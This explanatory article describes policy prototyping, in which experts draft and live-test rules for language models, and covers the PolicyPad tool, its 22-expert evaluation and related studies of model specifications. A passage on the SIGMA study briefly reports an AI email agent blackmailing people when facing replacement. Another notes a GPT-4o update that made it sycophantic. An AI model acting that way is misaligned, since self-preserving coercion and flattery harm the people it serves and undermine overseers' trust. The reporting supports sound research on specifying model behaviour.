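# Policy prototyping for language models: how stakeholders draft and test rules for model behaviour together

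## Written policies for language models and the workshops that led to the method

Policy prototyping is a way of writing rules for a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A small group drafts the rules together, immediately tests the draft on a model that follows it, and revises it based on what the model does. Feng, Cheong and colleagues at the University of Washington proposed the method in *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (2024), a short paper that grew out of workshops where mental-health clinicians helped OpenAI write rules for its models.

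Such a group produces an LLM policy, a text that describes acceptable and unacceptable behaviour for a model and includes any definitions and context a reader needs. A developer then uses the text to instruct or train the model. OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models are both LLM policies. "Policy" here does not have its reinforcement learning meaning, which is the rule a program uses to pick its next action.

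A developer can apply a policy to a model in two ways. The first is to put the text into the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The model itself doesn't change. It processes the policy along with the conversation, so an edited rule takes effect in the next reply. The second is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further until it follows the policy without the text in its prompt. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, an AI system judges a model's answers against written principles, and its judgements become the reward signal for further training. Fine-tuning requires data, computing power and a new round of tests, so no developer would do it just to try out one sentence.

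A model does not always follow a written rule, even when its developer has trained toward it. OpenAI's Model Spec is an example. The latest version is dated October 29, 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls it "our public description of how we want our models to behave". OpenAI's staff write it chiefly for human readers. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), they then "train toward it, evaluate against it, and improve it over time". They try to keep the text up to three months ahead of the models' actual behaviour, and they warn that training can lag behind an update or teach behaviour that contradicts it. When OpenAI tested its models against the Spec, GPT-4o had an overall compliance rate of 72% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. A small part of that gap comes from judging the older model by newer rules.

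### The participatory ceiling

Developers who ask outsiders for rules tend to do so before training a model. In Collective Constitutional AI, for instance, members of the US public proposed and voted on principles, and Anthropic then trained a model on the result. Feng and colleagues object that participants can see what their input did only after the developer has trained, tested and released the model, so they have no chance to fix a rule that backfires or does nothing.

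They call this limit a "participatory ceiling". The phrase comes from Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), who used it more broadly in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* for the limit on how far affected communities can shape a model that its maker intends for almost every use. Suresh and colleagues attributed this limit to the companies that own the models, which have little incentive to share control, and to the lack of a particular setting in which people can apply what they know to a general-purpose model. They imagine a high-school teacher who has to say whether "being respectful" matters more in a model than "conveying clear intentions", when the same teacher could say a great deal about a tutoring program in their own classroom.

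Live testing answers only part of this complaint. Suresh and colleagues wrote that the effect of people's input on a model is "neither guaranteed nor transparent". Trying a draft on a model gives a group some transparency but no guarantee, because the company still decides what to train on and whether to release the model. Suresh and colleagues grade participation on a scale from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership, and they found that projects for writing rules with the public stayed at consultation in what was at stake. Policy prototyping does not change that. The method does fit their advice to work on one field at a time, such as clinical care, where it is clearer whom to invite and which harms to look for. But they wanted bodies such as nonprofits, unions or local governments to own the rules for each field, and the developer hosted the workshops behind policy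 prototyping.

### Why a model is easier to prototype than a law

Prototyping is ordinary practice in design. A designer makes a rough version early, shows it to people, finds out what is wrong with it and makes another before anyone has spent much money. Some policymakers have tried to do the same with public policy, and the name "policy prototyping" comes from them. They can show a rough draft to the people it would affect and collect objections, but they can't see how it works in practice before it becomes law. The effects of a new housing rule, for example, may take years to appear.

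With a language model, the group can test its draft without waiting, by putting it into the system prompt, typing in a question and reading the answer. Kevin Feng, the paper's first author, gave an example at an online event that OpenAI published as *Collective Alignment* (2024). Suppose a policy tells the model to consider both sides of controversial political issues, and a Canadian user asks how the Green Party's position on carbon emissions compares with those of the New Democrats, the Liberals and the Conservatives. The question involves four parties, so "both sides" is the wrong instruction, and the drafters can see this as soon as they try the case. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how a quick test can catch a fault in a sentence that everyone in the room would have approved.

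These tests may not predict how the final model behaves, though, because the group tests a model that has the policy in its system prompt, while the developer may later fine-tune a different model on the finished text. Feng and colleagues reasonably present system prompting as a means of "proof-of-concept experimentation", but they do not measure whether the two models would behave alike. OpenAI lists reasons to doubt that they would: a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then act differently in situations the training did not cover. A quick test is therefore more reliable for finding bad rules than for confirming that a rule works.

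### From cases to scenarios

The University of Washington team had come to policy writing through the law. On its project page, the team asks what it would mean for a chatbot to be "harmless" when people use it for online therapy, and notes that the same answer may be legal for one user and illegal for another. Because broad principles don't settle such questions, the team proposed an approach for AI similar to that of common-law courts, which decide particular cases and reason from those to the next one.

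*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) develops this approach for legal advice. The team started with 33 "seed cases", questions a person might ask a chatbot, mostly taken from a Reddit legal-advice forum and lightly edited. In one, the owner of a mobile-game company that sells its users' data asks for a legal strategy. In August 2023, the team held six online workshops in which 20 legal experts saw the cases and five kinds of reply a model could give, from a flat refusal to a specific answer citing statutes. The experts discussed which replies would be appropriate and what their judgement depended on. For the game company, the factors included where it operates and whether children play its games. GPT-4 then wrote variants of each case by varying such factors, for example by changing whether the advertisers also collect data. Finally, the team planned to have members of the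 public rate the replies and fix badly written variants.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the legal scholar Caputo argues that this approach is attractive because people who would never agree on a principle, or on what it means, can often agree about a particular case. (Caputo has since begun working with the team.) Caputo describes the researchers as holding that cases are a better foundation than written principles, but the team itself proposes only that cases supplement constitutions. In its later work, the team calls the cases scenarios and uses them to write and test rules.

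OpenAI funded the project through a program that gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. The company also set up its own group to bring the teams' prototypes into its work on steering models. It reported this in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024), the same month the mental-health workshops began.

### The fifteen-week study

The 2024 paper gives few details about where its evidence came from. It mentions "an industrial AI lab" but names neither the lab nor the field, and the sample scenarios in its appendix, about start-up equity, parole and eviction, are stand-ins that protect the experts' confidentiality. An enlarged team, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025), later identified the company as OpenAI and the field as mental health in *PolicyPad*, which they presented at the CHI conference in April 2026.

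OpenAI and a few outside researchers, including the Washington team, held 19 workshops by video over 15 weeks, from January to April 2024. Each lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Nine clinical mental-health experts in the United States took part. Four had a PhD in clinical psychology, four had the more practice-oriented PsyD and one had a master's degree. Not all nine could attend every workshop. OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid the experts, and OpenAI or one of its collaborators set each agenda. The researchers took notes and led some of the sessions.

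In the earlier weeks, the experts sorted sample user queries into a taxonomy. They argued over labels, decided when to merge or split them, and assigned them to queries. Later they proposed, amended, merged and voted on rules in a shared spreadsheet. The two tasks overlapped a good deal. The study ended with a half-hour group interview in the final workshop. Feng then coded the transcripts, starting from themes in the team's notes. Neither paper mentions a second coder.

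In the 2024 version, one expert, E2, suggests an "[urgency] rating scale" from zero to ten. In the later version, E2 wants the model to ask people how safe they feel right now, in case they can't reach a professional quickly. Knowing the field makes it clear that these rules were for conversations with people who might be in danger. The experts wrote them without being able to see what a model would do with them.

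### Four principles and the observations behind them

Feng and colleagues drew four guiding principles from the workshops. The defining one is to experiment directly, with quick feedback. The experts kept making assumptions about how a rule would change the model, but they couldn't check them because they had no policy-informed model, meaning one that had been given their draft and told to follow it. The PolicyPad paper describes one case in which the group barred the model from playing down a user's feelings. Clinicians can sometimes do this to good effect, but E3 thought it would be hard for a model to judge when. Nobody could see whether the ban worked. E9 warned more generally that a rule may seem good, but "it may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". E7 wanted to take the user's place and see how closely the answers followed the policy.

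The experts clearly voiced a need, but this isn't evidence that meeting it produces better policies, because nobody met it for most of the study. In the last three workshops, the researchers showed early versions of the drafting tool that became PolicyPad. Two of the three versions were mock-ups in the design program Figma, so the experts probably had a working policy-informed model for only part of one session. They had open internet access throughout and could have tried their ideas on any public chatbot, but Feng and colleagues never saw one of them do it, which is slight evidence against the need. The researchers suggest that the experts were busy or didn't know how to set a system prompt, and both explanations seem likely enough. But people don't always use what they ask for, and we can't tell from this study whether these nine would have.

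Another principle is to work together live. Earlier methods mostly collected judgements from people who worked alone and at different times. The experts here all said that meeting was pleasant and productive. E1 remarked that clinicians "get stuck in our heads" because they work alone so much. E9 recalled being adamant about a point until a colleague mentioned something E9 had not considered. The group also settled some disagreements on the spot, for example about what a user had meant by a query. Feng and colleagues think this would have taken longer in writing, but concede that this may not hold for every dispute. They had no second group working separately for comparison. People who have stayed with a paid project for 15 weeks are also unlikely to complain much in a group interview.

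The advice to keep the draft rough, or "low-fidelity", came from seeing time wasted on wording. E3 began to group the rules under themes and found that wording the themes "was taking up the bulk of our time". E9 preferred to say what the policy needed rather than "spend forever trying to wordsmith" it. E5 felt the same about an exercise in writing ideal replies. At the OpenAI event in April 2024, Feng was already calling the problem a "rabbit hole" of small changes that made no use of what the experts knew. The authors recommend collecting the experts' judgements in rough form and leaving the polishing to automated methods afterwards.

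I would be wary of this one if I were running such a group, and so might OpenAI be.

OpenAI's staff report that they can often reach consensus on the Model Spec, especially when they write the tradeoffs down "precisely enough that disagreements become concrete". Loose wording can hide a dispute. It can also misdirect a model, and in Feng's example the trouble came from two words, "both sides". Some of the time the experts spent on wording was surely wasted, but it isn't clear from the study which part.

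The remaining principle is to work from scenarios. The workshops offer the most evidence for this one, because the researchers could observe how the experts used scenarios. After reading one, E1 realised that the model should ask how severe a person's dark thoughts were, how long they had lasted and what support the person had. E3 added that it might ask how much the user could afford to pay for therapy and use the answer to make a referral. Seeing the same problem repeatedly also helped. E7 said of the model's replies, "I keep seeing this thing over and over and it's incorrect", and concluded that it needed a rule.

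The policy then depends heavily on who picks the scenarios. A family physician at the April event asked whether the pickers' biases would pass into the policy. Feng agreed that the selection needs care and suggested letting communities propose and vote on cases. Easy scenarios are also a problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have overdetermined answers, so readers learn nothing from them about the difficult cases.

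Teddy Lee, a product manager on the OpenAI team that worked with the grant winners, raised a different doubt at the same event. Lee said that clinicians may know best how to encourage a certain behaviour, but it isn't clear that they should decide which behaviour to encourage. Whether a chatbot should send a troubled user to a human professional or keep talking, the issue in E3's idea about referrals, is partly a question of values. Feng and colleagues reply, in effect, that an "expert" can be anyone with close experience of the subject, such as teachers who adapt a model for their own schools. They had not tried the method with such people when they wrote.

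The researchers had hardly tried the method with anyone. They write that they "performed policy prototyping" in the workshops, but by their own definition the group must be able to test its draft on a model, and the experts had no way to do that. The paper is best read as a proposal that draws on interviews and workshops. It does not compare the method with another or measure whether the resulting policy was any good. The researchers acknowledge that live sessions may take considerably more time and money than sending out annotation tasks. They argue, without giving figures, that richer discussion and early agreement can make up for this. They released the paper as a preprint in September 2024, and in 2025 Feng presented *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* as a talk at the Workshop on Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

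The paper also did not include a tool for the method. A group can write together in Google Docs, but it cannot test the draft on a model there or keep its scenarios next to the rules they bear on. The authors left such a tool to future research, although Feng had shown the OpenAI audience a screenshot of PolicyPad five months earlier.

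## How a drafting session works and what PolicyPad does

In the PolicyPad paper, Feng and colleagues provided the missing tool and turned their principles into a four-step procedure: reviewing scenarios, agreeing on heuristics, drafting the policy and testing it.

### The four steps

Someone has to prepare the scenarios before the group meets. These should resemble real use as closely as possible, and an organiser with access to a chatbot's logs could use conversations from the logs if they can protect users' privacy. The group reads a few scenarios and learns how the model currently behaves, what kind of person is asking and which replies look wrong.

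The group then agrees on its heuristics, a short checklist of qualities that the policy text should have. The idea comes from interface design, where reviewers check a product against general rules of good practice. Feng and colleagues gave their groups three initial heuristics: statements should be clear and precise, a statement that applies only in some scenarios should say so, and the policy should draw on how professionals in the field work. A group can add others, for example that the policy must explain its technical terms. The group then judges each version of the draft by the same standard. The researchers also hope that heuristics will shift the experts' attention from wording to substance, although the first heuristic still requires them to discuss wording.

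The group uses the heuristics and the faulty replies to write instructions for the model. In the researchers' running example, a policy on financial advice, the drafters might tell the model to use cautious, neutral language, mention its limits early in the conversation and refer some users to a licensed adviser.

To test the draft, the group has the model answer the scenarios again with the draft in hand. They read the new replies and decide what to change. If a reply is disappointing, they may reword the draft, add a heuristic or write a new scenario for something the first few missed. They repeat this until the session ends. The final policy is whatever is in the document at that point, even if the model still handles some scenarios badly.

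### Writing and testing in PolicyPad

PolicyPad is an open-source web application built around a shared document, much like one in Google Docs, with the heuristics at the top and the policy below. Each person also has a private sidebar with a gallery of scenarios and a model that follows the current draft. The sidebar is private so that people can pursue their own worries and try awkward cases without the group influencing them.

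The tool divides a scenario into three parts: the user's newest message, the model's newest reply, and the background, which is everything said before them. A user can test the policy by regenerating the newest reply, which the model writes from the background and the newest message under the current draft. The background stays the same, including the model's earlier replies. A long scenario therefore can't test a rule like "mention your limits early", because regenerating the newest reply doesn't change the opening. The group would have to test such a rule on a scenario with a single turn.

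A user can also continue the conversation by typing the next message, which shows whether a rule still works when the person pushes back or adds a fact. Users can add the extended conversation to the gallery for others to try, and anyone can write a new scenario from scratch.

To share a scenario with the others, a user types "@" and its title, which puts a small button in the document. Anyone can click the button to open the scenario in their own sidebar. Flagging a bad reply makes the button glow orange.

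People often want to argue about a rule before it takes effect. They can put it in a drafting block, which everyone sees but which doesn't affect the model, like a comment in computer code. Once they agree, they move the text into the policy.

When someone saves the policy, PolicyPad stores that version as a "snapshot" and regenerates the newest reply in every scenario. The group can then see whether a rule written for one conversation has made the replies in another worse. Programmers rerun old tests after changing code for the same reason. PolicyPad doesn't score the replies, so people have to read them, and they can compare them with replies from earlier versions.

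Each snapshot also triggers a check by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which compares the policy with the heuristics and highlights any that appear unmet. The group can override the result, which the researchers meant as a starting point for discussion.

The most unusual feature is the spotlight, which opens a scenario as a card in the shared document. The group edits the model's reply there until they are satisfied with it. o4-mini then uses the edits, the policy and the heuristics to propose a statement that would steer the model toward the edited version. If the group accepts the statement, PolicyPad adds it to the policy. This helps people who recognise a good reply more easily than they can state a rule for it. But one edit can fit several rules. A clinician who cuts three sentences from a reply to someone in crisis may want short replies in a crisis or short replies in general,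 and o4-mini may propose the wrong rule. The obvious way to check is to try the proposed rule on other scenarios.

### The model and the design sessions

The model under test is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta released in December 2024. PolicyPad puts the policy into its system prompt, with extra instructions urging the model to follow it. Feng and colleagues wanted a model that answers much as ChatGPT or Claude would but has no policy trained into it beyond basic guardrails. Meta leaves further safeguards to whoever uses the model, and the team added none. They did not use the newer Llama 4 because of reports that it had been narrowly optimised for particular benchmarks.

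This choice makes the effect of a draft easy to see, since few older rules compete with it, but it also makes the test less realistic. The researchers later write that a group needs a model that behaves like the one users will meet, usually a leading commercial model. Those models have policies trained into them. A rule that changes Llama's behaviour may add nothing to a model that already behaves that way, or it may conflict with something the developer taught the model.

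The clinicians from the OpenAI workshops shaped the tool in three design sessions. In the first, they saw a plain shared editor with a chatbot beside it, while the scenarios were in a separate Google Doc. They returned to the scenarios at almost every step and wanted to see how policy changes affected the model's behaviour. So the second version had a scenario gallery, saved versions of the policy and a side panel that could expand over the whole editor. This separated writing from testing too much. E9 had liked writing a rule and watching the response change in the first session, and asked whether that was still possible. For the third version, the researchers moved the scenarios into the document as buttons and added an explicit save command, which E4 preferred because it let users choose when to compare replies. The experts then asked for a way to flag replies to the group and for a less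 cluttered sidebar, and the team met both requests in the final system.

### An illustration: asking for the jurisdiction

This example is invented, but one group of legal experts in the later study wrote a rule much like the one it starts with.

Suppose three lawyers are drafting rules for how a model answers legal questions. In one scenario, a tenant asks how long a landlord has to return a deposit, without saying where the flat is. The model confidently gives a number of days. The lawyers know that the deadline differs between states, so they write: "Ask for the user's jurisdiction before a full answer." When one of them regenerates the reply, the model explains that the deadline depends on the state and asks which one the tenant lives in.

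The group takes a snapshot, and the model answers every scenario again. In another scenario, the tenant has already mentioned renting in Los Angeles County, but the model still asks for the jurisdiction, as the rule requires. California has one deadline for the whole state, so the question only delays the answer. A lawyer flags the reply. The heuristic about scope helps identify the problem, which is that the rule applies to every conversation when the group needs it only in some.

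In a drafting block, they try a narrower version: "If the answer depends on local law and the user has not said where they are, ask before giving a full answer. If they have said, use that place and do not ask again." They move it into the policy, take another snapshot and read both replies. The model should now answer the tenant in Los Angeles directly and still ask the tenant who named no place where they are.

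The new rule also has a gap. One lawyer, playing the tenant, continues the Los Angeles conversation and asks whether the landlord may raise the rent. Some cities in the county have their own rent rules, so this time the model should ask which city, but the group has just told it not to ask again. They could spend another round on this. They should also regenerate each reply a few times before trusting it, because a language model can give different answers to the same message.

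### From a rough policy to a trained model

The session produces a rough policy. A finished policy, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, also has polished wording, worked examples and often legal approval. Feng and colleagues leave turning the rough policy into a finished one to future work. In 2024 they recommended automating the polishing, which could use programs that search for better prompt wording, or training on AI feedback. They would hold the sessions after a model's basic training and before the developer trains it on a finished policy, so somebody else still has to edit the text, fit it to the developer's other rules, train the model and test it again.

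One way to build a specification into a model is to train it on the answers it gives with the specification in its prompt. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, a specification adapted from Claude's constitution. The model wrote its own test questions, answered each one 16 times with the specification in its prompt and judged the answers. The researchers then trained it on the best answers, without the specification. In a test where an AI email agent faces replacement, the average rate of unethical actions such as blackmail fell from 79.1% to 3.8%.

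When the specification contained only safety principles, training reduced misbehaviour most, but the model's score on harmless tasks dropped from 76.6 to 66.8. Training reduced misbehaviour less when the researchers kept only the titles of the principles. This is a problem for rough policies, because people in a live session give many of their reasons aloud, and a list of short rules won't contain them. Whoever finishes the policy should probably work from the recording as well as the document. The researchers also warn that their method amplifies the model's own interpretation of the text, so training could entrench a misreading that nobody caught.

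Different models interpret the same text differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole Model Spec and asked each whether replies to a set of questions complied with it. Any two models agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 across the three. Much of the disagreement came from differing interpretations of the principles. The questions forced a choice between two values, so the models would probably disagree less about everyday conversations.

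Models also disagree about ordinary conversations when the rules are vague. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real chats and 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. Five open models, including PolicyPad's Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether replies complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases. That measure needs only one dissenter in five, and most of these rules are far less concrete than "ask for the jurisdiction". But a rule to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment" was among the five that caused most disagreement, and the financial policy in the PolicyPad paper also asks for "cautious" language. The models tended to agree more when the researchers told them how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or broadly. He and colleagues suggest that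 the same rules could produce significantly different results if a developer starts from a different model.

Training doesn't remove the differences between models. In *SpecAlign* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues drew ten small sets of rules from OpenAI's specification, generated training examples for each and trained three open models on them. On the first set, compliance reached 0.99 out of 1 in Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B but only 0.66 in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama had also started lowest, at 0.52, so part of the gap may be due to ability. Other training signals can also outweigh the written rules. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification, and OpenAI blamed how it had weighted its feedback signals (*SpecEval*, 2025).

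Some rules are impossible to follow together. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, confirmed five contradictions among 405 rules in the August 2026 Model Spec. One rule is that the model should change only what the user asked it to change in a text. Another is that code meant for use should run. If a user asks only for comments to be added to a program that has a syntax error, and wants only code back, the model has to break one of these rules. Not all five contradictions are as clear. In one, a parent who has put a child at risk asks to hear that she isn't a bad mother. One passage permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery, so a model can satisfy both by withholding the reassurance.

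When the researchers looked for these conflicts by giving a model the whole document and asking for contradictions, it reported 16, and human reviewers rejected them all. The model did better when they gave it related rules in groups and required it to describe a specific situation in which no reply could satisfy both rules. For PolicyPad, this is a good reason to test rules on scenarios and not rely on a general check like o4-mini's.

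PolicyPad runs a draft on one model. A group could also try its scenarios on two or three others, ideally including the one the developer plans to train. If a rule works on only one model, its success probably depends on how that model interprets the wording, and the group can reword the rule before training begins.

### Other drafting tools

Other tools divide the work differently. *Policy Maps*, by Lam, Bigham and colleagues, presents Policy Projector, which lets a single AI practitioner survey a map of model inputs and outputs, mark regions such as "violence" and attach if-then rules, for example to rewrite a violent output without its graphic details. This covers more conversations than a group could read together, but such rules seem better suited to removing content than to deciding when a model should ask a question. Feng and colleagues describe PolicyCraft, which Tzu-Sheng Kuo of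 the PolicyPad team and others introduced in 2024, as a tool for discussing cases and voting on them asynchronously. That is easier to schedule than a live session, though the group loses the quick exchange that the clinicians valued. IBM's tools take on the step that PolicyPad leaves out. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, store a policy as a structured text file that lists, for each risk, what a reply may and may not contain. Their software looks for conflicts between policies and turns each policy into hostile questions with acceptable answers. The team used this data to train LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights. In trials of the format, six legal and technical staff cut 102 ready-made policies to 80, and three legal experts wrote a new one. The three experts copied the files into Word to edit them and track changes, so PolicyPad's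 designers were probably right to build their tool around an ordinary-looking document.

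## What the study with 22 experts found

Feng and colleagues tested whether PolicyPad's features help by having 22 experts write policies with it and with a simpler tool. The experts wrote four times as many novel rules in PolicyPad, but their peers did not rate the resulting policies higher.

### Two tools, 25 minutes each

Ten of the experts worked in mental health and twelve in law. To qualify, they needed at least two years of work with clients and an advanced degree, finished or under way. The mental-health experts had worked with clients for an average of 10.5 years and the legal experts for 5.6. Five of the mental-health experts and nine of the legal experts were still studying, most of the latter for a master's degree in law. Five of the mental-health experts had also taken part in the OpenAI workshops.

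The 22 experts worked in eight groups of two to four, with four groups for each field. Each group wrote two sections of a policy in a 90-minute session. One covered conversational tone, and the other covered guardrails, the firm rules that keep the model safe and within the law. Each group wrote one section in PolicyPad and the other in the baseline tool, with 25 minutes to draft each. The researchers varied which tool came first and which section went with it, so that neither practice nor an easier topic would favour one tool.

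The baseline had the same shared editor and the same Llama model following the draft, so its users could also test a rule as soon as they had written it, but it lacked the scenario gallery, the spotlights and the heuristics. For each field, Feng had prepared ten sample conversations of one to five turns, five for each section of the policy. The conversations were based on realistic questions from earlier research, with replies written by Llama. PolicyPad's users could see the full conversations, while the baseline's users could ask for a Google Doc with only the first user message from each.

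PolicyPad's demonstration also took longer, at 15 minutes compared with five for the baseline. The experts spent part of that time trying out the features, which gave them a little more contact with the scenarios before the timed work began.

### How the researchers judged novelty

The researchers called a statement novel if it added an idea, consideration or approach to existing written policies. They compared each statement with the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and the principles from their own earlier workshops with legal experts. The comparison included no equivalent principles from clinicians, so the researchers checked mental-health rules against less material than legal ones.

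GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, first screened each statement three times, using prompts that defined novelty differently and required a justification for each answer. For statements rated novel all three times, GPT-4.1 then extracted the most relevant passages from the existing policies, and two members of the research team used these to decide independently whether the statement was novel. They discussed their disagreements and, if they still couldn't agree, counted the statement as not novel.

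Before that discussion, the two colleagues, working from the same passages, had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.41. Kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of items on which two judges agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each judge called half of the statements novel, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.41 would mean that they actually agreed on about 70% and disagreed on about 30%.

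Feng and colleagues believe their count is conservative because every doubt counts against novelty. This is mostly right, since the two judges could remove statements that GPT-4.1 had wrongly passed but never saw the ones it had wrongly rejected. Errors in finding passages, however, would inflate the count. If GPT-4.1 overlooked the sentence in the Model Spec that already contained a rule, the judges could easily mistake the rule for a new one.

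A strict standard also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between the tools, because it lowers both counts but not necessarily by the same proportion. A long, specific statement is harder to match to a general document than a short one, and PolicyPad may have encouraged longer statements. The description of the procedure doesn't mention hiding from the judges which tool each statement came from.

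### Four times as many novel statements

The paper gives the number of novel statements and their share of the whole, which together imply the totals.

| | PolicyPad | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Novel statements | 40 | 10 |
| Share of all statements | 51.9% | 18.2% |
| All statements (implied) | about 77 | about 55 |
| Statements that were not novel (implied) | about 37 | about 45 |
| Median peer rating, importance | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
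| Median peer rating, agreement | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The groups wrote slightly fewer familiar rules in PolicyPad than in the baseline, but many more new ones, about five per group compared with one or two.

The researchers report no significance test for this difference. The 132 statements aren't independent, because those from one group come from the same few people and the same conversation. A simple test that ignores this would give a p-value well below 0.001, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the tools made no difference. It would be fairer to compare the tools group by group, but there were only eight groups. A sign test would give p = 0.008 if all eight wrote a larger share of novel statements in PolicyPad, and p = 0.07 if seven did. The gap is probably real, but the ratio of four to one could easily change with eight other groups.

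In a survey after the sessions, the experts rated policies written by another group in their field. They used five-point scales to rate whether a policy addressed important considerations and whether they agreed with it. Ratings did not differ significantly between the two tools for importance (p = 0.65) or agreement (p = 0.74) on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired ratings. Feng and colleagues suspect that ratings were high for both tools because people in a profession learn similar priorities in training.

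This result doesn't establish that the policies were equally good. The test ignores raters who gave both policies the same score, and the statistic for importance (W = 6) suggests that only about five people gave different scores. Still, the study has evidence only that the policies were newer, not that they were better. The raters also judged the text, and a policy can read well but fail when a model follows it. Having outside clinicians and lawyers compare the model's replies under the two sets of rules would have come closer to measuring quality.

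### Three kinds of new rule

Many of the new rules covered when the model should refer a user to a professional. Group MH01 let the model offer empathy and reassurance, but wanted it to defer to a therapist if the user showed signs of needing a behavioural intervention, such as exposure and response prevention. In this treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, patients face what they fear without performing their rituals. The lawyers in L03 wanted the model to "always defer the conversation to a legal expert" if a user wants or needs to share confidential information, because the conversation may involve legal privilege. L04 wanted the model to answer "what can I do" questions and defer on anything beyond that.

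Other rules set out specific procedures, especially for emergencies. MH04, for example, wanted the model to respond succinctly in a crisis.

The third kind required the model to ask for key facts before helping. One legal group wanted it to find out the user's jurisdiction first. While testing their drafts, six of the eight groups checked whether the model asked for the information it needed.

Some of these rules are less novel than others. In the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) already told the model to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate", so a rule about jurisdiction applies an existing principle to a particular field. L04's rule resembles an example in the April edition, where a user asks whether to buy a company's stock. The approved reply declines to give direct advice but offers to look up analyst reports and set out the arguments on each side.

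MH01's rule adds more because it names a point at which the model should encourage people to seek further support. The April edition tells the model to encourage this "when appropriate" and not to recommend specific treatments, but it doesn't specify when encouragement is appropriate. L03's rule about confidential information also has no counterpart in OpenAI's passages on legal advice. The Model Spec's section on "privileged" information protects things like a developer's hidden instructions, not what a client tells a lawyer.

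The documents have changed since the researchers made their comparison. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions of the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and Anthropic has a new constitution for Claude. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania, with sample replies. But its advice on referring people to professionals stayed general, so MH01's and L03's rules would still have added to it. A recount against today's documents would have more text to match, so both tools would probably score somewhat lower.

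MH04's rule, by contrast, asks for a succinct reply, and here the clinicians and OpenAI seem to want different things. In OpenAI's document, the approved reply to a user who admits to suicidal thoughts begins with several sentences of sympathy, gives two crisis lines and ends with encouragement. OpenAI marks a curt referral to a therapist and a hotline as a violation, though a succinct reply needn't be that cold. The count of novel statements doesn't distinguish between rules that nobody at the company thought of and rules that someone there considered and rejected.

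### What the experts made of the heuristics

Several participants said the heuristics gave their group a common purpose. P3 felt they kept everyone "on the same page about the purpose of the policy". P7 appreciated the heuristics as a reminder but suspected developers would need them more, since clinicians already know most of what they cover.

The heuristic about professional practice had the clearest effect on what people wrote. It led three of the mental-health groups to discuss motivational interviewing, a technique in which a therapist helps clients find their own reasons to change. MH01 asked the model to summarise the conversation from time to time. MH02 asked it to repeat or paraphrase what the user had said, but to avoid motivational interviewing when someone was at immediate risk of harm.

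The same heuristic raised the issue of confidentiality. Therapists have to break it in some circumstances, such as when a client may hurt someone, and they tell clients this early on. MH03 wanted the model to give a similar warning and to remind users in those circumstances that the conversation was not confidential.

The lawyers were less willing to apply their professional rules to a model. P17 pointed out that the rules don't bind non-lawyers and suggested deleting the heuristic. P19 noted that if the rules did apply, the model could not suggest answers at all. The researchers had also asked the peer raters how well each policy satisfied the heuristics, but dropped that question from the analysis after finding that not all the experts accepted the heuristics.

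Groups rarely changed the starter list, but some added to it as their drafts grew. MH02 and L03 each asked for explanations of technical terms, and L02 added that no two statements should conflict.

### Spotlights and the rules that o4-mini wrote

Participants liked editing replies together in the spotlight. P22 valued being able to point to the exact part of a reply that needed to change. P11 thought PolicyPad suited group work and said that the baseline "felt more like a personal tool".

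Participants' behaviour in the baseline is better evidence than these compliments. P4 asked to share a screen to show the others a reply. P7 wanted P8 to share another reply so that they could work from it together. The groups ended up pasting replies into drafting blocks, the parts of the document that the model ignores. They evidently wanted to look at the same reply together, whether or not they had used the spotlight before.

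The experts accepted every rule that o4-mini proposed based on their edits. P17 said the suggestions helped when it was hard to put a thought into words, and P10 called the feature a potential "huge time saver". In MH04, drafting started slowly but sped up considerably once the suggestions arrived.

The 100% acceptance rate may overstate the quality of the suggestions. P7 liked them "even if they weren't necessarily dead on", because they prompted other ideas. Participants also had only 25 minutes to write a policy, which gave them little reason to turn down a finished sentence. The researchers observed that participants seldom challenged one another, perhaps out of politeness, and they may have been just as reluctant to reject the software's suggestions.

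Some of the 40 novel statements may be o4-mini's, which matters for the main result. Feng and colleagues don't say how many suggestions it made or whether they counted them. If half of the 40 came from o4-mini, removing them would leave 20 novel statements out of 57, or 35%, which is still almost twice the baseline's share. PolicyPad's share would fall to the baseline's level only if o4-mini had written about 32 of the 40, or four for every group. That seems unlikely in 25 minutes, so the AI's contribution probably explains only part of the gap.

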